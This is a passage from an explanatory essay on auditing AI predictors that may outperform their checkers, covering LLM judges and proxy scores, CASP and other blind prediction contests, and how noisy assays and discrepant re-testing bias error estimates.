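The theorem assumes that the laboratory picks its experiments at random, as a January 2026 revision of the paper states explicitly. The chemist's two groups from active testing show how much this assumption matters. As a judge, the chemist rejects all 1,000 hard molecules and approves the 9,000 easy ones. The model is wrong on 410 of the hard molecules and 90 of the easy ones, so the chemist's agreement with the experiments is 93.2%, below the model's accuracy of 95%.

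When the assays are chosen at random, these proxy scores make 100 assays as useful as 143. Also using the chemist's groups to allocate the assays raises that figure to 247, with the same information.

The possible gain is larger still for the ideal judge that flags 1,000 molecules and misses none of the model's 500 errors. If the auditor knew that the unflagged molecules contained no errors, all 100 assays could go to the flagged ones, and the estimate would be as precise as one from about 1,900 random assays. Because the auditor doesn't know this, some assays have to go to the unflagged molecules. Putting 50 in each group would still match the precision of 950 random assays, but from 50 error-free results among the unflagged molecules, the auditor could only conclude with 95% confidence that their error rate is below 5.8%. The judge therefore reduces the number of assays needed for a good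 estimate, but it helps much less when a laboratory has to certify the model.

Dividing the cases into groups doesn't by itself remove the limit. Dorner and colleagues split MMLU into its 57 subjects and calculated the factor for the judge's contribution within each. When GPT-4 judged Claude and Llama 3.1 405B, which are both stronger, the factor was below 2 in every subject. When those two models judged GPT-4, the factor exceeded 2 in six subjects with Claude as the judge and in one with Llama. These factors exclude any gain from the grouping itself, which is the source of the chemist's advantage.

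### If the judge's error rates are known

The theorem also assumes that the auditor has to learn how reliable the judge is from the same experiments. If the auditor already knew, the limit would disappear. Suppose the laboratory knows that its judge rejects 90% of the model's wrong predictions and 10% of its right ones, and the judge rejects 14% of the pool. The laboratory can then find the model's error rate, e, without running any assays, by solving 0.9e + 0.1(1 − e) = 0.14, which gives e = 5%.

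Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, analyze this case. They choose the error rate that makes the assay results and proxy scores most probable, while restricting the judge's two rejection rates to values that the auditor considers possible. With n assays, N other predictions and exactly known rejection rates, the sample efficiency factor for large samples is

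1 + (N/n)ρ².

For the 90% judge, this is 1 + 99 × 0.25, or about 26, and it keeps growing as the laboratory adds predictions.

The estimate is accurate only if the assumed rates are. If the laboratory assumes that the judge rejects 8% of right predictions when it actually rejects 10%, the equation gives an error rate of 7.3% instead of 5%, and more proxy scores won't correct it. Shen and colleagues show that when failures are rare, the estimate is especially sensitive to the rate at which the judge rejects right predictions. At a 5% error rate, a mistake in that rate shifts the estimate 19 times as much as an equal mistake in the rate at which the judge rejects wrong predictions.

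The laboratory can't measure the judge's error rates precisely enough with its own budget. Among 100 random assays, about 95 predictions will be right, and the estimated share of those that the judge rejects will have a standard error of 3 percentage points. Error rates measured on older models may not apply, since a judge's mistakes depend on which model it is judging.

Shen and colleagues' practical method therefore learns a plausible range for each rate from the labelled cases themselves. This adds a small bias but lowers the variance. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the best unstratified alternatives. A 9% reduction is about what you would get from using 110 labels instead of 100. A version that grouped cases by the judge's confidence reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared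 with the strongest alternative.

Their theory assumes fixed values for the rates, so it doesn't cover ranges learned from the same labels. The judges in the main tests were also much larger than the models they judged. For instance, Llama 3.3 70B judged Alpaca 7B. The results are therefore little evidence about judges that are weaker than the model.

### Using the model's own confidence

If no other judge is good enough, the model could supply its own proxy scores by stating how likely each prediction is to be right. These probabilities are *calibrated* if, for example, 90% of the predictions made with 90% confidence are right.

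With random assays, using the model's own confidence can't beat the factor of two either. A model that answers yes or no gives the answer to which it assigns the higher probability, so its confidence c is at least 50%. The variance of the true score at that confidence is c(1 − c), which is at least half of 1 − c. Averaged over the pool, the remaining variance is at least half the model's error rate. The same limit applies to an equally accurate judge, so 100 assays here give at most the precision of 188 assays used alone.

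The laboratory could estimate the model's accuracy from its average confidence without running any assays, but only by assuming the calibration that the audit is meant to test. Without experiments, it couldn't tell whether a model that is 95% confident on average is 95% accurate or only 90%. It is safer to use the model's confidence to guide active testing, while still choosing some of the predictions to test at random.

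### Judges with more time or better tools

A judge may do better if it can reason for longer, search the literature or run a simulation. This removes the limit only if the judge then scores the model's predictions more accurately than the model makes them. Dorner and colleagues note that this can happen when checking an answer is much easier than producing one. Finding the factors of a large number can be hard, for example, but anyone can check proposed factors by multiplying them.

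Checking a binding prediction has no such shortcut, because a proposed answer of "yes" doesn't make it easier to tell whether the molecule binds. The judge has to solve the same problem as the model. More reasoning doesn't necessarily make judges more independent either, since Kohli found that the shortage of independent votes persisted when the judges reasoned step by step.

A slow physical simulation might still help if it were more accurate than the model and much cheaper than an assay. If it were right on 99% of molecules, with independent errors, it would make 100 assays as informative as 536. The laboratory would first need to show that the simulation was that accurate on this pool. With such a simulation available, the model would no longer be a superhuman predictor.

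## What do blind prediction contests such as CASP add?

If cheap checkers can't replace experiments, an auditor has to pay for new experiments or use ones that others are doing anyway. Structural biologists use protein structures that laboratories work out for their own research. Each new structure can test a model if the modellers submit their predictions first. In a *prospective blind assessment*, predictions are final before anyone outside the laboratory knows the result.

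The best-known blind prediction contest is CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, which has run every two years since 1994. Laboratories contributed about 1,300 structures to its first sixteen rounds, according to CASP's latest call for targets.

### How a round works

The seventeenth round, CASP17, began in April 2026 and had six steps:

1. Until 10 July, laboratories offered structures that they had not yet published, and agreed to keep them out of papers, preprints and conference talks until the modelling ended. They could also deposit a structure in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive, and mark it as a CASP target. The archive then holds it back for about eight weeks, as CASP explains in its instructions.
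2. From late April to the end of July, the organisers released the sequences of the targets, a few on each working day.
3. Modellers sent in up to five models per target. Automatic servers usually had 72 hours and groups with human experts two weeks, according to CASP's *Questions and Answers*. For a complex of several protein chains, modellers first worked without knowing how many copies of each chain it contained, then tried again with that information.
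4. The laboratories delivered their experimental structures by 1 September.
5. Independent assessors compared the models with the experiments. CASP (2026) does not let assessors compete in the part of the contest that they judge.
6. The organisers post all the predictions and scores, and the groups have to describe their methods.

A leak can spoil a target at any point before the deadline. According to CASP's 2026 target list, the organisers cancelled an influenza antibody target after a week because a preprint had appeared. They dropped an RNA-protein complex after one day because another group had released its structure.

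### Turning a structure into a score

A predicted structure is a list of atom positions, so the assessors need a rule for how close is close enough. For single proteins, the traditional measure is GDT_TS, short for *global distance test, total score*. The assessor lays the model over the experimental structure and counts the percentage of amino acids whose central carbon atom lies within 1 ångström (a ten-millionth of a millimetre) of its measured position. The assessor repeats this for 2, 4 and 8 ångströms, finding the best overlay each time, and averages the results:

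GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈)/4.

If the four percentages are 70, 85, 95 and 100, the score is 87.5. A perfect model scores 100.

A single misplaced part has a limited effect on GDT_TS. Suppose a model places 95 of 100 amino acids exactly right and the other 5, in a loose tail, 20 ångströms from their true positions. GDT_TS is 95. The root mean square deviation (RMSD), which squares each distance before averaging, is 4.5 ångströms and makes the whole model look poor. GDT_TS is the fairer summary if the tail doesn't matter, but it is misleading if a drug binds to the tail, because all the errors are then where accuracy matters most.

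For complexes, assessors also check which amino acids touch across the boundary between two chains. Suppose a real boundary has 50 contacts, and a model has 40, of which 36 are real. Then 90% of the model's contacts are correct, and the model includes 72% of the real ones. The *interface contact score* is the harmonic mean of these two fractions, which is 0.80 here.

Unlike these scores, the rankings that make the news usually measure something other than accuracy. Kryshtafovych and colleagues describe how the organisers of the 2016 round converted each score into a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a model beat the average model on that target. The organisers then raised all negative z-scores to zero so that groups could try new ideas without being punished for failures. Under that rule, a group with z-scores of 4, −3 and −3 on three targets gets a total of 4 and beats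 a group that scores 1 on each. This is a sensible way to reward new methods, but a user worried about disastrous errors might prefer the second group.

### What blinding prevents

A model can do well on an old test because its developers trained it on the answers. In 2024, Martin Buttenschoen, Garrett Morris and Charlotte Deane measured an example of this in programs that predict how a small molecule sits in a protein. On an established set of 85 complexes, many of which were in its training data, the deep-learning program DiffDock placed 72% of the molecules within 2 ångströms of the right position. On 428 complexes released from 2021 onwards, the figure was 38%. The scores of two conventional programs that don't learn from such examples in the same way changed far less, so harder test cases can't explain most of the drop. The new set was not a blind contest, since its answers were already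 public. A blind contest prevents the same error by making the answers unavailable to everyone.

Even when a target's answer is new, a model may do well by copying a close relative already in the archive. In *RNA Puzzles*, a set of slides about a similar contest for RNA, Miao (2026) calls data leakage a real risk and proposes a separate category for predictions that had a template.

Developers can also choose a flattering measure after seeing their results. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, note that modellers usually count a small molecule as correctly placed if its RMSD is below 2.5 ångströms. A chemist choosing the next compound to make would probably want 1 ångström. AlphaFold3, the 2024 version of Google DeepMind's structure predictor, had a median error just over 1 ångström in CASP16, so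 about half its predictions fail the stricter test. In CASP, assessors choose the measures instead of the competitors. They may add measures that were not fixed in advance, but they also apply the previous round's measures where they can.

Selective reporting is the third problem. CAMEO, a continuous test of automatic servers, shows how large its effect can be. In one week with ten targets, a simple baseline server returned models for seven, with an average accuracy of 87.0 out of 100. Counting the three missing models as zero lowers the average to 60.9. If a developer published only the first number, it would be accurate for the seven proteins, but readers would not learn that the server had returned nothing for the other three.

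Even in a blind contest, the winner's score is biased upward as an estimate of its accuracy, because luck helps determine which method comes first. In CASP16, 110 groups used 200 methods. Suppose only 20 methods compete on 40 targets, and each has a 60% chance of getting any given target right, with independent errors. The standard error of each method's score is 7.7 percentage points, and the best of the 20 will score about 74% on average. Real entries are less independent because many use the same software, which makes the effect smaller, but the winner would probably still score lower on a fresh set of targets.

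### The record from CASP14 to CASP16

By 2018, modellers could get the overall fold of most proteins right. Two years later, at CASP14, DeepMind's AlphaFold2 reached a median GDT_TS of 92.4. Kryshtafovych and colleagues also track the best score any group achieved on each target. The median of these scores passed 90 in 2020 and has risen only slightly since, probably because the measurements are not accurate enough to show further improvement.

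*Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15* (2023) reports that most of the best groups on single proteins in the 2022 contest used AlphaFold2 in some way, and that no group stood out. The large gains were in protein complexes, which CASP tests jointly with CAPRI, a contest on how proteins interact. *Impact of AlphaFold on Structure Prediction of Protein Complexes*, by Lensink, Brysbaert and colleagues, reports that groups produced high-quality models for about 40% of the targets, up from 8% two years earlier.

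CASP16, in 2024, used 101 targets from 56 laboratory groups, and the results varied widely by type of problem:

| What the groups predicted | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single proteins | 54 proteins or parts of proteins | No fold missed |
| Protein complexes | 40 targets | Over 30% highly challenging |
| RNA | 42 targets | Almost all poor without a related known structure |
| Position of a small molecule in a protein | Four sets, 228 complexes in total | AlphaFold3's median error just over 1 ångström |
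| Strength of binding | Those complexes with measurements | Rank correlation of 0.42 |
| Several shapes of one molecule | 10 targets | 5 partial successes |

*CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* describes predicting the folds of single proteins as a nearly solved problem. Large proteins are still harder to predict. On 21 of the proteins or parts of proteins, even the best model had a GDT_TS below 90, and 18 of these came from targets with at least 500 amino acids.

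Each group got only about a quarter of the highly challenging complexes right, according to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*. Many of these were antibodies bound to their targets. Structure predictors rely on pairs of positions that change together across related species, which suggests that they touch. An antibody and the virus protein it attacks have not evolved together in this way, so the predictors lack that evidence. One group did well by combining an older physics-based method with many runs of AlphaFold, but its models were still poor for three of the eight antibody complexes.

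The binding results are the closest to the example of the 10,000 molecules. Kendall's τ, the rank correlation in the table, is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A value of 0.42 means that the predicted order was right for about 71% of pairs of molecules. The groups did no better when they were given the experimental structures of the complexes, so knowing exactly where a molecule sits was not enough to predict how tightly it binds.

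Even the good results on position came from a fairly easy test. Pharmaceutical companies supplied the four sets from projects on well-known proteins, and the archive already held related complexes. Kryshtafovych and colleagues cite a separate benchmark in which such methods did much worse on novel complexes. CASP16 had only one target that required new classes of molecule, and one group predicted its position accurately.

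The RNA results are a good argument for blind testing. In CASP16, the best deep-learning methods for predicting RNA structure did no better than traditional ones, although developers had claimed that deep learning had solved the problem. Both kinds of method failed badly when no related structure was available. A likely reason is that the archive contains far fewer RNA structures than protein structures to learn from.

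### The 2026 round

CASP17 concentrated on problems still open, with categories for immune complexes, proteins with small molecules, nucleic acids, molecules with several shapes, difficult proteins and protein complexes, and estimates of model accuracy. By 9 June, 269 groups had registered, 74 of them automatic servers, according to CASP's running count.

The number of targets depends on what one counts. CASP expected 50 to 100 targets. CASP's *Target List* (2026) has 66 entries that contain RNA or DNA, including two that were cancelled. Some molecules appear more than once, for example with and without a protein partner. The full list had 177 entries by the end of 8 July and kept growing, partly because the organisers released most complexes twice. CAPRI's *Round 65*, the joint part of the contest, had 54 targets.

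CASP planned to post the assessors' results the day before its conference opened on 30 November. That evening, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua published *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026), which reports that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin placed first in single proteins, immune complexes, complexes overall and several accuracy-estimation tasks. The team ran several prediction programs side by side and selected among their models.

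This news comes from the supercomputer centre itself, so it deserves some caution. CASP ranks groups by category, by stage and separately for servers, and one of the first places was among servers only. The report also gives no scores. A team can come first on immune complexes and still get most of them wrong, so the ranks don't show whether anyone has solved the problem that CASP17 set out to test.

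### How well models predict their own errors

In CASP, a model's builders also state how accurate they expect it to be. AlphaFold gives each amino acid a confidence score, which is an estimate of its LDDT. LDDT measures, from 0 to 1, how well the predicted distances between nearby atoms match the experiment. If these scores are reliable, a user can see which parts of a structure to trust without running an experiment.

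In CASP16, a team called MassiveFold generated about 8,040 models per target with many variations of AlphaFold, and other groups had to pick the best five. *Highlights of Model Quality Assessment in CASP16* (Fadini, 2025) describes this as a new kind of challenge, alongside the usual tests of overall and local accuracy for complexes. The assessors measured how much accuracy each method lost by choosing its top-ranked model instead of the most accurate one. Across 24 single proteins whose models differed substantially, AlphaFold2's own confidence scores had a median loss of about 0.02 LDDT, while the best independent methods lost about 0.05.

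An outside method for estimating the accuracy of a model's predictions adds little if it is weaker than the model, as the theory of proxy scores would suggest. CASP considers model builders' estimates of their own accuracy consistently reliable for proteins, and it has stopped testing outside estimates for single proteins. In 2026, it began asking builders to estimate their own accuracy on RNA, DNA and small molecules in proteins, where there is much less evidence that these estimates are reliable.

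For the boundaries between proteins in a complex, no participating method matched a simple consensus, which favours the model most similar to all the others. The consensus had a median loss of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. But it needs hundreds of models and, like a panel of language-model judges, can't catch an error that most of its members share. Shared errors are a real danger when nearly all the groups start from AlphaFold.

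The selection test shows that confidence scores can rank the models of one protein by quality. The ranking would be the same if every score were ten points too high, so the test doesn't show that the scores are calibrated.

CAPRI tests separately whether participants can produce a good model and whether they can recognise one. After the prediction deadline, it shuffles the submitted models, removes the names and asks a second set of participants to choose up to ten. If nobody picks a good model, checking whether the set contained any shows whether the field needs better methods for choosing models or for producing them.

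### How far the results reach

CASP has about a hundred targets, as many as the laboratory has assays, but it splits them among several kinds of problem. If the 54 single proteins and parts in CASP16 had been a random sample with no missed folds, the 95% upper bound on the rate of missed folds would be 5.4%. Poor results on three of eight antibody targets give a 95% interval of 9% to 76% for the rate of poor results. These samples can reveal a breakthrough as large as AlphaFold2 or a failure as large as the one on RNA, but they are too small to show that an error rate is low.

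The targets also aren't a random sample. Someone had to want the structure, manage to determine it, and agree to keep it secret. In 2022, laboratories suggested 103 structures and the organisers released 98, but later cancelled five because no structure was available in time. Proteins that are hard to measure may well be hard to predict too, so dropping them may make the models look better. The sample provides even less evidence about proteins that nobody can measure.

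CASP now prefers difficult targets, which can lower a model's score below its accuracy on the proteins that biologists want to model. Its call for targets gives laboratories a rule of thumb about AlphaFold3: "If it struggles, we want it." Suppose a model gets 95% of ordinary proteins right and 40% of difficult ones, and a fifth of the proteins that biologists want to model are difficult. The model is right on 84% of them overall, but it would score only 40% in a contest made up entirely of difficult ones.

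This resembles active testing, except that in active testing the auditor knows each molecule's chance of selection and can weight the results accordingly. Nobody knows the chance that a given protein ends up in CASP, so no weighting can turn CASP scores into an error rate for all proteins. For the same reason, a fall in the average score from one round to the next may only mean that the organisers found harder targets. In 2024, the assessors of complexes suspected that easier targets explained part of a small improvement.

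Some of the targets are also closely related. Of the 54 joint CASP–CAPRI targets in 2026, seven pair the same Lujo virus protein with different antibodies, and another seven pair one of two measles virus proteins with antibodies. A model that gets the Lujo protein wrong may fail on all seven of its targets. The formula for the number of independent judges also applies here. If the results on those seven targets have an average correlation of 0.5, they give about as much information as 1.75 independent targets.

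For almost every target in CASP16, at least one group placed the small molecule accurately, but most individual methods failed on a substantial number of targets. The best-of-any-group figure shows that existing methods can solve the problem, but it isn't the error rate of any model a laboratory could use, because the laboratory would have to know in advance which group to believe for each target.

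### Contests that test molecules in the laboratory

CASP tests predictions against structures that laboratories were going to determine anyway. The organisers of other contests pay for experiments to test the predictions. In CACHE, the Critical Assessment of Computational Hit-finding Experiments, teams predict which molecules in commercial catalogues will bind a given protein, and the organisers buy and test those molecules.

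In the first CACHE challenge, whose results appeared in 2024, teams looked for molecules that bind to a part of LRRK2, a protein linked to Parkinson's disease. No molecule was known to bind to that part. Twenty-three teams chose 1,955 molecules in total, and 73 (3.7%) bound with a K_D below 150 micromolar, which is weak for a finished drug. The teams then chose similar molecules for a second round. Two different kinds of assay eventually confirmed binding for seven families of molecules, with K_D values from 18 to 140 micromolar.

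CACHE is close to the problem of the 10,000 molecules, but it tests only molecules that a team predicts will bind. It therefore measures how many of those predictions are false alarms, but not how many binders the team missed among the molecules it rejected. The comparison between teams is also rough. Each team submitted 85 molecules on average, and a team with no hits among 85 could still have a true hit rate of up to 3.5%, nearly the average for the whole contest.

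The Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre has run blind tests of crystal structure prediction since 1999. Participants get the chemical diagram of a compound and predict how its molecules pack together in a crystal, which affects properties such as how fast a drug dissolves. In the sixth test, reported in 2016, they could submit lists of 100 candidate structures for each of five compounds. Every experimental structure except one crystal form of a drug candidate appeared in at least one submission.

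That success allows for many errors, since a list of 100 candidates can contain 99 wrong ones. The seventh test, reported in 2024, therefore had a separate stage in which participants ranked a common set of structures by stability. It covered seven systems. Many groups reproduced the crystal structures of a small agricultural chemical, but few succeeded on the more complex systems. Even a method that got all seven right could have an error rate of up to 35% on similar compounds, by the exact bound for error-free tests.

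Protein-design contests test molecules that didn't exist before. In 2024, the Swiss company Adaptyv Bio invited people to design proteins that bind EGFR, a protein involved in many cancers. In the first round, 5 of 201 tested designs bound EGFR (2.5%), and in the second, 53 of 400 did (13%). Entrants in the second round could learn from the results of the first, so the increase can't all be credited to better models.

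A much larger contest, the Yangtze Cup, opened in China on 24 September 2026 (Jiang, 2026, *“长江杯”全球AI蛋白质设计挑战赛启动*). Its organisers promise to make and test at least 5,000 designs for free, including small antibodies and other compact binding proteins, and offer a million yuan in prizes. If 10% of the designs bind, 5,000 tests will give an overall hit rate with a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. However, the organisers will screen the entries before testing, so the hit rate will describe only the designs that passed the screen, not everything the models produced.

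A design contest also counts errors differently from a prediction contest. In a prediction contest, the organisers choose the targets, and a model has to make predictions for even the hard ones. A designer can avoid difficult regions and submit only the proteins that the model is most confident about. A high hit rate therefore doesn't show that the model could tell binders from non-binders in a pool that someone else had chosen, although it is useful to someone who needs a few working binders.

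### Who pays for the audit

CASP costs little for what it delivers, because the experiments were already funded from other research budgets. It still needs staff to collect targets, keep them secret and process more than 100,000 models. The US National Institutes of Health has long funded this work, but in July 2025 *Science* reported that the contest was close to ending because the grant money was running out.

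Later that month, Google DeepMind agreed to give CASP a one-time gift to keep it running for about 12 months, according to a report from the news site STAT that the forum user boboviz (2025) shared. The amount is not public. CASP17 went ahead, and its website still lists the National Institutes of Health as its sponsor.

CASP tests DeepMind's models, among others, and DeepMind researcher John Jumper sits on the contest's scientific advisory board. A donor would find it hard to influence the scores, because the answers are kept secret and assessors may not compete. These safeguards offer less protection against influence over which problems the contest includes, or whether it takes place at all.

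## What if the experiment is less accurate than the model?

Up to this point, the assays have always given the right answer. When they sometimes don't, an audit no longer counts the model's errors. It counts disagreements between the model and the assay. If the model is wrong on a share m of molecules, the assay is wrong on a share e, and their errors are independent, they disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

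disagreement rate = m(1 − e) + e(1 − m) = m + e − 2me.

The table shows what happens if the assay is wrong 2% of the time.

| Model's true error rate | Disagreement with the assay | Disagreements in which the assay is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.8% | 28% |
| 0.5% | 2.48% | 80% |
| 0.1% | 2.10% | 95% |
| 0% | 2% | 100% |

The last row is the *noise floor*, the disagreement that even a perfect model would show. Cutting a model's error rate from 0.5% to 0.1% barely changes its disagreement rate. To detect the change with 80% power, the laboratory would need about 24,000 assays per model, using a separate random sample for each. With perfect assays, it would need about 2,900 per model.

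Certifying a very good model also becomes harder. If the assays are perfect, 299 tests without an error are enough to certify an error rate below 1%. But with a 2% laboratory error rate, even a perfect model has only about a 1 in 400 chance of completing 299 tests without a disagreement.

An auditor who knows the assay's error rate, e, can correct for it. The model's error rate is m = (d − e)/(1 − 2e), where d is the rate at which the model and the assay disagree. This works fairly well for the model that errs on 5% of molecules, where 100 assays give a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for a perfect assay. For the model that errs on 0.1%, a small mistake about e ruins the estimate. If the true value of e is 2% but the auditor assumes 1.5%, the formula gives an error rate of 0.6%, six times too high, and if the auditor assumes 2.5%, it gives a negative error rate.

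Prediction-powered inference has the same weakness, because it corrects the predictions towards the assay results. Suppose 1% of the pool binds and a perfect model predicts this. The assay would show about 3% binders, most of them false positives, and the correction would move the estimate from the true 1% to about 3%.

Noise does much less harm if the laboratory only wants to know which of two models is better. As in the comparison with the expert, it can assay just the molecules on which they disagree. Suppose the 0.1% model is wrong only where the 0.5% model is wrong too. They then disagree on 40 of the 10,000 molecules, and the assay results will match the better model on about 39 of those and the other model on about 1.

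All of these figures assume that the model's errors are independent of the assay's. A model trained on one kind of assay may have learned that assay's errors as well. If laboratories stop their binding experiments too early, as Jarmoskaite and colleagues suspected many do, a model trained on the results may predict the same wrong values. If the model and the assay are wrong on the same 2% of molecules, they never disagree, and the audit finds no errors.

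### AlphaFold against the experiments

Structural biologists have had to ask whether the model or the experiment is wrong when the two disagree. One of their main methods, nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), records signals from the atoms of a dissolved protein, which researchers use to calculate an *ensemble*, a set of structures that all roughly fit the data. At CASP14, only five of AlphaFold2's 93 predictions scored below 70 on GDT_TS, and two of those were for proteins whose structures came from NMR.

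Fowler and Williamson (2022), in *The accuracy of protein structures in solution determined by AlphaFold and NMR*, tested both predicted structures and NMR structures against the NMR data. Their program, ANSURR, calculates how rigid each part of a structure should be and compares this with the rigidity inferred from the NMR signals. For one CASP14 target, the best prediction had a GDT_TS of only 45, but 51% of submitted predictions got better ANSURR scores than the best structure in the experimental ensemble.

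Researchers who re-examined the raw data for this target found that many signals were missing from the original list. They recalculated the structure and got one very similar to AlphaFold's prediction. The similarity is weak evidence by itself, because they used the prediction to guide the recalculation, but the missing signals were a real fault in the experiment. For another NMR target, the experimental structure was more accurate than every prediction.

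Fowler and Williamson then compared AlphaFold's predictions with NMR structures for 904 human proteins. On ANSURR's scale of 0 to 200, AlphaFold scored at least 50 points higher than NMR for 273 proteins (30%) and at least 50 points lower for 22 (2%). On average, AlphaFold scored 28 points higher than the typical member of an NMR ensemble but only 2 points higher than the best member. Much of its advantage came from hydrogen bonds that were missing from the NMR structures, leaving those structures too floppy. Some of AlphaFold's failures were on proteins where its confidence score was low.

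Rigidity is an indirect measure of accuracy, but other NMR data support the same conclusion. *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* reports that AlphaFold's models of small, fairly rigid proteins fit measurements of atomic distances and bond orientations at least as well as structures that experts built from those same measurements.

AlphaFold did worse against X-ray crystallography, in which researchers fit a structure into a map of the electrons in a crystal. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) compared AlphaFold's predictions with 102 high-quality maps calculated without using the published structures. The average correlation with the maps was 0.56 for the predictions and 0.86 for the published structures. Some of that gap is expected, since the published structures came from the same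 X-ray data.

Terwilliger and colleagues also measured a noise floor by checking how much crystal structures of the same protein differed when it had packed into different crystals. They compared 926 such pairs.

| | AlphaFold and a crystal structure | Two crystal structures |
|---|---|---|
| Median distance between matching backbone atoms | 0.6 Å* | 0.3 Å |
| Backbone atoms more than 2 Å apart | 10%* | 5% |
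| Side chains in a different position | 20% | 6% |
| Side chains clearly incompatible with the other structure's data | 7% | 2% |

*Only where AlphaFold's confidence was above 90 out of 100. The side-chain figures include confidence scores down to 70.

The last column shows that two good experiments can also differ by more than 2 ångströms, partly because proteins bend to fit their crystals, so not every confident AlphaFold prediction that far out is necessarily wrong. But differences of this size are about twice as common with AlphaFold, so many of AlphaFold's are probably real errors. AlphaFold therefore seems to be more accurate than a typical NMR structure and less accurate than a good crystal structure.

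Sánchez Rodríguez, Simpkin and colleagues (2024) later used AlphaFold to look for mistakes in published experiments. In *Using deep-learning predictions reveals a large number of register errors*, they searched 16,662 structures with fairly blurred data (a resolution of 3 to 5 ångströms). In a *register error*, the protein chain follows roughly the right path, but its amino acids are shifted along it by one or more places. They flagged possible errors in 2,954 structures (17%), although these covered only 2.3% of the amino acids.

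For 403 of the suspected errors, the archive also held a sharper structure of the same protein. In 350 of these cases (87%), the method found no error in the sharper structure, which suggests that better data had corrected a mistake. This check is not fully independent, because AlphaFold may have trained on the sharper structures. The experimental maps provide better evidence, because the search didn't use them. When Sánchez Rodríguez and colleagues shifted the amino acids to match AlphaFold's prediction, the fit to the map improved in about 80% of cases.

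AlphaFold was wrong in some of the other cases. The human protein calcineurin can fold in two ways, and one published structure contains both. The search flagged the less familiar fold as an error, but the "corrected" version fitted the data worse. A separate program that compares structures directly with their maps flagged only 90 of the 1,556 suspected errors it could have detected. A disagreement with AlphaFold is a good reason to recheck an experiment, but not enough to overrule it.

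### How wrong labels can defeat active testing

Wrong results can do more damage when the auditor chooses cases unevenly. Berrada and colleagues had one conspicuous failure on film reviews, when the large Llama 2 model with examples in its prompt was both the target and the surrogate. To find the cause, they removed the 45 sentences with a loss above 5 (the model had given the recorded label a probability below 0.7%) from the pool of 10,000, and the failure became less severe. It disappeared when they removed all 136 sentences with a loss above 3 (a probability below 5%). When they inspected the removed sentences, 75% of the 45 and 67% of the 136 had wrong labels.

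Judging by its selection rule, active testing probably tended to avoid the mislabelled sentences. If both models confidently give the correct answer for a mislabelled sentence, the surrogate predicts almost no loss, so the sentence has a small chance of selection and a large weight. If it is selected, the wrong label produces a huge loss, which the weight then multiplies.

For example, a loss of 5 with a weight of 10 adds 0.5 to the estimated risk in a sample of 100, while a correct answer given with 90% confidence has a loss of only about 0.1. This may also explain why the smaller, 7-billion-parameter surrogate worked well in the same test. With a less confident surrogate, these sentences would be more likely to be selected and would therefore have a smaller weight.

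A laboratory can't copy the filter, because Berrada and colleagues already had every label and the laboratory has to pay for each one. The filter also makes the model look more accurate than it is, because about 45 of the 136 removed sentences had correct labels and the model's very confident predictions on them were wrong.

Even without such extreme weights, noise makes active testing less useful, because the chemist can predict where the model will fail but not where the assay will. With perfect assays and the chemist's hard and easy groups, the best split made 100 assays as useful as 247 random ones. If the assay is wrong on 2% of molecules in both groups, the best split includes about 24 hard molecules instead of 35, and 100 assays are only as useful as about 156 random ones with the same noise.

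### Re-testing only the disagreements

A laboratory that trusts its model may be tempted to repeat only the assays that contradict it. Researchers who evaluate medical tests call this *discrepant analysis*. They compare a new test with an imperfect older one, use a better test to resolve the disagreements, and assume that both tests were right when they agreed.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advised against this in 2007. FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* works through an example with 220 patients, in which the better test is always right:

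| | Patients | New test's real errors | Errors that re-testing finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tests agree | 211 | 7 | 0 |
| The tests disagree | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 220 | 8 | 1 |

The two tests originally agree on 95.9% of patients. After re-testing, the new test appears to be 99.5% accurate, but its true accuracy is 96.4%. Re-testing can turn a disagreement into an agreement, but never the reverse, so the apparent accuracy can only rise. The FDA points out that it would rise even if a coin flip settled the disagreements.

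How misleading the result is depends on how many errors the two methods share. Suppose the laboratory assays all 10,000 molecules, and the model's 500 errors are independent of the assay's 200. The model and the assay are then both wrong on 10 molecules, so a perfect second test of the disagreements would find 490 of the model's errors. If the assay's 200 errors all fall on molecules that the model gets wrong, the second test would find only 300.

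Researchers have continued to use the method. *Verification of the ProPneumo-1 assay* describes a test for bacteria that cause pneumonia. For one species, the test initially detected 91% of the positive samples and correctly cleared 96% of the negative ones. Both figures rose to 100% after researchers re-tested the disputed samples. *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay* re-tested disputed samples in 2024 and took the majority result of three tests as the new reference. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* was more careful, investigating the disagreements but leaving the original scores unchanged.

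The bias disappears if the laboratory also sends a random sample of the agreements to a reliable second test and weights the results to represent all the agreements. *Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard* gives a way to calculate confidence intervals for this design without assuming that the two original methods err independently. Ruling out shared errors still takes many tests. If the laboratory re-tests 20 agreements and finds no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate among agreements is 14%.

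### Measuring the noise

The laboratory can estimate how noisy its assay is by repeating it. If each assay has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, two assays of the same molecule will differ 3.9% of the time. For numerical results, half the average squared difference between repeats estimates the noise variance. The auditor can subtract this estimate from the average squared difference between the model's predictions and the assay results.

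A small set of repeats gives only a rough estimate of the assay's error rate. If 100 molecules assayed twice produce 4 mismatches, the rate could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 5.2%. That range is too wide to distinguish a model that is wrong on 0.5% of molecules from one that is wrong on 0.1%.

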